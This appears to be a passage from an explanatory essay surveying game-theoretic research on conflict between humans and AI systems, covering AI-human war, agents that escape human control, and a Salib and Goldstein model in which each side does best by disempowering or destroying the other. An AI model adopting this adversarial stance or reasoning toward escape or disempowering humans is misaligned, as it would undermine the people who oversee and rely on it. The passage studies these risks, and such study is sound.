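Goldstein argues that AI systems could fight a war against humans without first forming a government, because most modern wars are civil wars, which loosely organized groups can fight. But he also thinks that AIs may lack some of what helps states limit their wars. Two states can agree to spare each other's cities and civilians. AI systems may have neither, which would make it harder for humans and AIs to find limits that each side expects the other to respect.

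The comparison with states also fails if one side is far stronger. A commenter on a forum post about Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objects that the dangers of advanced AI may be more like a natural disaster, which nobody can negotiate with, than a rivalry. Goldstein accepts part of this and limits his analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power, because models of strategic conflict don't apply when the gap in power is like that between people and ants.

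AI systems may also fail to act rationally. Clifton warns that some systems may follow a messy mix of decision rules, especially if people remain involved or if developers train them by evolutionary methods. DiGiovanni and Clifton think that game theory may eventually describe advanced agents better than it describes humans. Experiments with language models so far support the warning more than this prediction. A rational agent facing such systems would have to allow for their mistakes, as Mearsheimer thought a rational state would have to allow for reckless neighbours.

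Unlike states, most AI agents have an authority above them. If a shopping assistant breaks an agreement, a court can hold its owner responsible, and its developer can switch it off. The models fit best where this authority is weak or absent, such as between the military systems of rival governments or among agents that have escaped human control. Hammond and colleagues point out that the law on AI agents' contracts and on liability for the harm they cause is still underdeveloped, so the authority may be weaker than it looks even in ordinary commerce.

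In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that this missing law could itself cause conflict between humans and AI. *From Conflict to Coexistence* calls their article a notable exception to an almost complete lack of formal models of this relationship. They use models to argue that under today's law, humans and AIs would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does. Both sides are then greedy types in the sense used here, so learning the other's type would not reassure either side.

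Their proposed remedy is to let AIs make contracts and hold property, as corporations do. Trade could then make peace more valuable to both sides. Suppose attacking a restrained opponent is worth 1.5, peace is worth 1 and l is 2. If trade raises the value of peace to 2, attacking a restrained opponent is worth less than peace, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt with a trust threshold of 0.5/2.5, or 0.20. Humans and AIs could then keep the peace, but only if each was at least 80% sure that the other valued trade more than conquest.
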